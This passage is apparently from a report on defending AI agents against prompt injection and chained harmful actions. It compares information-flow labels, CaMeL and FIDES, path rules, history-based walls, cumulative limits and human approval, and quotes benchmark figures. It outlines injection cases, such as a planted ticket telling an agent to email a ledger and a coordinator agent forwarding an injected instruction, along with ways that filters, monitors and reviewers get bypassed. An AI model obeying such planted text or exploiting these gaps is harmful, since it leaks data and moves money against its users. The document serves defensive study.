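The third property in Meta's rule includes changing state, so the rule also covers authority chains, accumulation and commitments that begin with untrusted text. But an onboarding agent that takes instructions only from the HR department has just two of the properties, and it can still add itself to the payroll group. The rule also doesn't prevent inference, because an agent needs only access to private data to work out a colleague's salary. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against an agent's own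 mistakes or excessive privileges.

### Following the ledger through its labels

Information-flow control lets an agent keep all its tools and watches what happens to the data instead. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to each piece of data. One records whether it comes from a trusted source, and the other lists who may read it. Anything derived from several pieces takes the stricter label. If x has the permitted readers R₁ and y has R₂, then a text based on both has the readers

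R₁ ∩ R₂,

and it is untrusted if either x or y is.

Suppose the finance administrator asks for a summary of the day's tickets, and one ticket contains an instruction to mail out the ledger. The labels on the agent's context, meaning everything the model has read so far, change as follows:

| Step | Is the context trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The administrator asks for a summary | Yes | Anyone |
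| The agent reads the customer's ticket | No | Support and finance staff |
| The agent reads the ledger | No | Finance staff |
| The agent tries to email the ledger to a stranger | No | Finance staff |

Before the email leaves, software outside the model checks it against two rules, and the email fails both. A consequential action must come from a trusted context, and every recipient must be allowed to read what the agent is sending.

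In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a tool that sends data can run if it passes either rule. The administrator could then have the agent send a ledger extract to a new auditor, provided the agent has read no outside text, because a trusted request counts as a deliberate decision to share. An email to a finance colleague would also pass, even after the agent had read the ticket. Planted text could still trigger that email, but the data would reach only someone allowed to see it.

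Labels would stop the reconciliation agent from giving an outside auditor raw invoice rows in a harmless-looking file. The file inherits the rows' permitted readers, so the auditor cannot receive it, whatever its name and even if the auditor is on an approved list. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) traces the principle that restrictions travel with the data to military and commercial security models that long predate language models. However, the summary totals inherit the same readers, so labels also block the totals that the user wanted the auditor to have. A person or a further rule has to release them, because the labels do not distinguish a harmless total from the rows behind it.

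An agent's choice of actions can also leak secrets. Costa and colleagues guarantee only that secret data does not flow directly to the wrong place, so someone who can see which tools an agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something. The scheduling assistant, for example, hinted at a confidential interview by offering a slot. Preventing such leaks would mean barring the agent from almost every visible action after it had read anything secret, which they consider too restrictive.

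A more everyday problem is that a single ticket makes the whole context untrusted, so the supplier agent could read a supplier's question but not send an answer.

### Keeping outside text away from the planner

Two systems from 2025, Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, reduce this problem with an arrangement that Willison proposed in 2023. One model chooses the tools without seeing untrusted text, and a second, "quarantined" model reads that text but has no tools. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how CaMeL does this:

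1. The planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the results in variables that the planning model cannot read.
3. When the task requires reading a result, for example to summarise it, the program passes it to the quarantined model.
4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and can check it against a policy before each tool call.

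For the ticket summary, the program would fetch the tickets, have the quarantined model summarise them and return the answer. The planted instruction could spoil the summary, but it could not add a call to the ledger because the program would already be written when the model read the tickets.

FIDES decides its steps as it goes, so it can do more. It hides a result only if reading it would make the context less trusted or less widely readable. It can also ask the quarantined model for a restricted answer, such as a yes or no on whether an inbox contains a meeting request, which leaves almost no room for a planted instruction. It can read the full text if it has to, but it can then no longer take consequential actions.

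On AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o and none against FIDES with its rules on. With the rules off, 21 succeeded, so hiding the text was not enough by itself. The protection was expensive in tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Type of task | Unprotected agent | FIDES with rules on |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 59.0% |
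| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues say that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent working under the same rules. But compared with an unprotected agent, the average of the four completion rates falls from 84.3% to 50.0%. Better models recover some of this loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

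Part of the loss is unavoidable, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the rules forbid. An agent that pays invoices does much the same thing. The labels in the test were also unusually good, because the researchers marked as untrusted every field that an attack in the benchmark used, whereas a company labelling its own data has no list of the fields attackers will use.

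CaMeL has similar drawbacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered task success on industrial maintenance tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They had set no data policies, so the drop came from fixing the plan in advance. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), CaMeL also needed 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output as an unprotected agent for the median AgentDojo task.

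Companies could use a filter instead. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), 17.5% of newly generated attacks succeeded without any defence. CaMeL cut this to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of the tasks, while PromptArmor, a filter that uses a model to detect attacks, let through 7.5% and completed 90%. PromptArmor looks like the better choice for an agent that can do little damage, but its result is less reassuring for one that can move money, because attackers can adapt to the filter. Kolluri and colleagues cite a study whose attacks got past a dozen such defences with little difficulty.

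CaMeL's fixed plan also doesn't stop an attacker from supplying false data for the plan to use. Ji and colleagues tested a smart-home agent whose owner asked it to let in a daughter, using the ID in a recent message. The agent followed the right plan, but text planted in the message supplied the attacker's ID, so the agent let the attacker in. A policy could require IDs to come from a trusted source, but it would then block the owner's genuine request too. The same problem arises when a supplier emails new bank details to a finance team.

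### What the 2026 successors add

CaMeL protects one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the coordinating agent then put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request and sent the email as well.

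This is the same failure as the inbox agent that passed a planted payment request to a finance agent. The fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter blocks anything from a tool from entering the instruction channel. On a version of AgentDojo split between several agents, average attack success was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0% with multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance tasks, the second channel reduced task success by a further 3.2 points.

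The models themselves have improved more than those averages show. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in that test without any protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, since adaptive attackers in larger tests have succeeded against every leading model.

Smaller models still need these defences. *CapLite* (2026) reports that CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks on small models. CapLite, a new defence, let through none and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL at less than a fifth of the cost, but it completed only 29% of tasks when under attack. Progent, which uses rules that a model writes for each task, completed 40.6% but let through 676 attacks.

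Prudentia, Microsoft's successor to FIDES, gives the planning model the rules in advance. The model can then avoid reading an untrusted email it does not need when doing so could block later actions. With OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES.

### Rules about paths

SEAgent, a January 2026 framework from Ji and colleagues, uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy sets which actions are allowed and the agents cannot change it. The framework does not change how the agent plans. It draws a graph of each run, with a point for every user, agent, tool and database and an arrow wherever information passes between them. Someone labels each tool in advance by what it acts on, whether it reads or changes things, how sensitive it is, and how private and trustworthy its results are.

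A rule then describes a forbidden path. One rule blocks any path from an outside, unverified source to a tool that makes a moderately or highly sensitive change. Another blocks any path from highly sensitive personal data to the email tool. If an administrator labelled the ledger as highly sensitive personal data, the second rule would stop the agent from emailing it to a stranger. It would also stop a proper reply to a supplier, unless the administrator added a condition on the recipient's address.

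SEAgent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.1% to 0%. Its effect on task completion is less clear, because Ji and colleagues measured that on other benchmarks. On one of them, SEAgent made slightly more correct tool calls than an unprotected agent on tasks with one tool or at least three, but fewer on tasks with two (71.3% against 79.3%). It wrongly blocked only two tasks, both after the agent had consulted Wikipedia. In a version that used SEAgent's memory component, accuracy on two-tool tasks fell from 74.4% to 50.0%.

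There is less evidence that SEAgent protects systems with several agents. It was tested against a multi-agent attack in only one case study, where an untrusted search agent asked a smart-lock agent to open the front door and SEAgent blocked the request. The larger multi-agent test measured speed and task success with the rules switched off.

SEAgent also clears its graph after each request. A memory model can bring back earlier events that seem relevant, but forty refunds made in response to forty requests would normally appear as forty short graphs that each look harmless. SEAgent allows any path that matches no rule, so an administrator has to anticipate each dangerous combination.

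*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a simpler rule of this kind that checks for the lethal trifecta during the run. The agent may read any file, but once both untrusted text and sensitive data have entered its context, it can no longer send email. The rule would not affect an agent that never combines the two in one run, but the supplier agent combines them whenever it answers a question about a payment.

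### Rules that depend on history

Financial firms had a way to limit sequences of actions long before AI agents existed. Under the "Chinese wall" policy of Brewer and Nash, what a consultant may read depends on what they have already read. In an example from Sandhu (1992), a new consultant may open any company's file. After opening bank A's file, they may not open another bank's, but they may still open an oil company's. *The Chinese Wall Policy*, a university lecture, adds that a consultant may not write to one company's file while able to read unsanitised information about a different company, since they could copy it across.

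A company could build similar walls for its agents. If someone had used an agent to read a department's wage total in the ledger, the company could block their access to tickets about that department's new starters, which would prevent the salary calculation. But somebody has to foresee that the two records reveal a salary when combined, and few people would expect a laptop request to help reveal one.

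The wall also has to use each person's history across every agent they use. If the history is kept per session, a user can get around the wall by starting another session. If it is kept per shared agent, one clerk's question about bank A stops the next clerk from asking about bank B. Keeping a history for each person is impossible when the systems behind those agents record only a maker's account.

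Other rules concern the order of actions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the program that CaMeL generates before any of it runs. In its examples, a security team's agent can cut a computer off from the network. One rule requires the agent to request approval first, and another requires it to eventually resolve or escalate every ticket it opens. If the program breaks a rule, the checker finds a path through it that breaks the rule, and the model tries to repair the program.

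CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans in a test, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote those plans by hand to include faults that CaMeL was not designed to find, so the result shows what such rules can express but is little evidence of how often they would help. The approval rule establishes that the plan asks for approval, but not that anybody gives it, and the "safe" plan in the test cuts off the computer without checking the answer.

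Nor does CaMeLoT count. It treats a loop as something that may run any number of times, so it could demand a check before each refund but not cap the total. That takes a cumulative limit. For a refund of a to a customer, the payment system would require

paid + pending + a ≤ limit,

where "paid" and "pending" cover every agent and every session in, say, a week. With a limit of 2,000 euros, the fifth refund of 490 euros fails. The payment system is the best place for this sum because all the refunds pass through it, whichever agent asked. An attacker could still spread refunds over many customers, so the company would also want an overall limit. That one should lead to a review instead of a flat refusal, because the refunds may all be genuine.

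For commitments such as contract renewals, rules based on the amount or the sequence of actions cannot reliably distinguish proper cases from improper ones. The company can instead reserve the last step for a second person. That person should decide in the finance system itself, using the original documents and without asking the same agent for advice.

### Settings that administrators already have

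Companies can separate dangerous combinations of actions now, without waiting for research systems. Administrators of Microsoft's Power Platform can write data policies that sort connectors into business and non-business groups, and a maker cannot combine connectors from both groups in one agent. Putting the ledger in one group and a public messaging service in the other removes that route for every agent the policy covers. This control is coarse, though. If the company mail connector can also send to outsiders, the administrator must either keep it out of the ledger's group or find another way to restrict recipients.

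Withholding a tool from one agent achieves little if that agent can call another that has it. For ServiceNow, AppOmni recommends dividing agents into teams by job, which would have stopped the agent that summarised tickets from finding the one that copied the protected record. This is less convenient for the company, because agents on different teams also cannot help each other with legitimate tasks.

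AppOmni also recommends supervised execution for powerful agents in Now Assist, so that a tool waits for a person's approval before it runs. In the planted-ticket attack, the administrator would have seen a proposed update to a ticket, and might have stopped it if they noticed that the new text came from a record the ticket's author could not open. A similar approval step did not stop BodySnatcher, because the attacker gave the approval.

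Monitoring during the run can catch chains that nobody wrote a rule for. The monitor that kept its own security notes stopped most chained attacks in tests. A monitor has to be able to block the agent's next call, because an alert that arrives after an email has been sent only helps the investigation.

### How much can a person catch?

Most of these controls refer unresolved cases to a person for approval. Approval works best when the harmful step is visible. An administrator will probably refuse a request to send the ledger to an unfamiliar address, but has no reason to object to a 490-euro customer refund. The administrator would have no more reason to object to the fortieth such refund unless the approval screen also showed the previous thirty-nine.

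Reviewers can also develop what Kolluri and colleagues call "confirmation fatigue", in which people who see too many prompts begin to approve them without thinking. Meta likewise says its rule can fail when a user blindly confirms a warning. Repeated attempts also help an attacker. If a reviewer wrongly approves one harmful request in ten, an attacker who can prompt five independent requests has about a 41% chance of getting at least one approved.

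There are good measurements of how often agents ask for approval. Using o3-mini, Kolluri and colleagues found that an agent that sought approval for every consequential action needed about 48 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed. Adding labels and asking only when a call broke a rule reduced this to 32, and FIDES needed 19. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19 approvals, compared with 37 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

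These figures assume that reviewers always judge correctly, so they measure how much attention the reviews demand but not how accurately reviewers judge. Reviewers would probably take more care over each prompt if there were fewer of them, but the experiment did not test that.

One way Prudentia reduces the number of approvals also makes each decision more consequential. Suppose an email lists ten jobs for the agent. The user can approve ten separate actions or vouch once for the email, after which the agent treats it as trusted. If an attacker has added an eleventh job, a user who approves each action separately has a chance to notice it before approving it, whereas a user who vouched for the email after a quick look has already authorised it.

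Vendors are moving away from constant prompts. Willison notes that Anthropic has made auto mode, which spares the user from approving each step, the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans. This is a sensible response to fatigue if something dependable makes the routine decisions. A second model is a weak substitute when it reads the same planted text. The reviewer in the Codex test did so and accepted a false claim of consent. Labels are a better basis because the attacker's words cannot change them. Kolluri and colleagues suggest also showing them to the reviewer, who would then see, for example, that the account number in a request to pay an invoice came from an outside email.

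The table below assumes that a company has set up each control correctly and that no call can bypass it. "Stops" means that the control prevents the chain from finishing. "Limits" means that the control prevents only some versions of the chain, such as those that begin with planted text, or that it relies on someone's judgement.

| Control | Data flow | Authority | Accumulation | Inference | Commitment |
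|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the lethal trifecta | Limits | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Rule of Two | Limits | Limits | Limits | Misses | Limits |
| Labels and path rules (CaMeL, FIDES, SEAgent) | Stops | Limits | Limits | Misses | Limits |
| Chinese wall | Stops | Misses | Misses | Limits | Misses |
| Rules on the order of actions (CaMeLoT) | Stops | Stops | Misses | Limits | Limits |
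| Cumulative limits across all sessions | Misses | Misses | Stops | Misses | Misses |
| Separate connectors and agent teams | Stops | Limits | Misses | Limits | Misses |
| Approval by the user, including supervised execution | Limits | Limits | Misses | Misses | Limits |
| Independent second person for the final step | Limits | Limits | Limits | Misses | Stops |
| Monitoring of each run | Limits | Limits | Limits | Misses | Limits |
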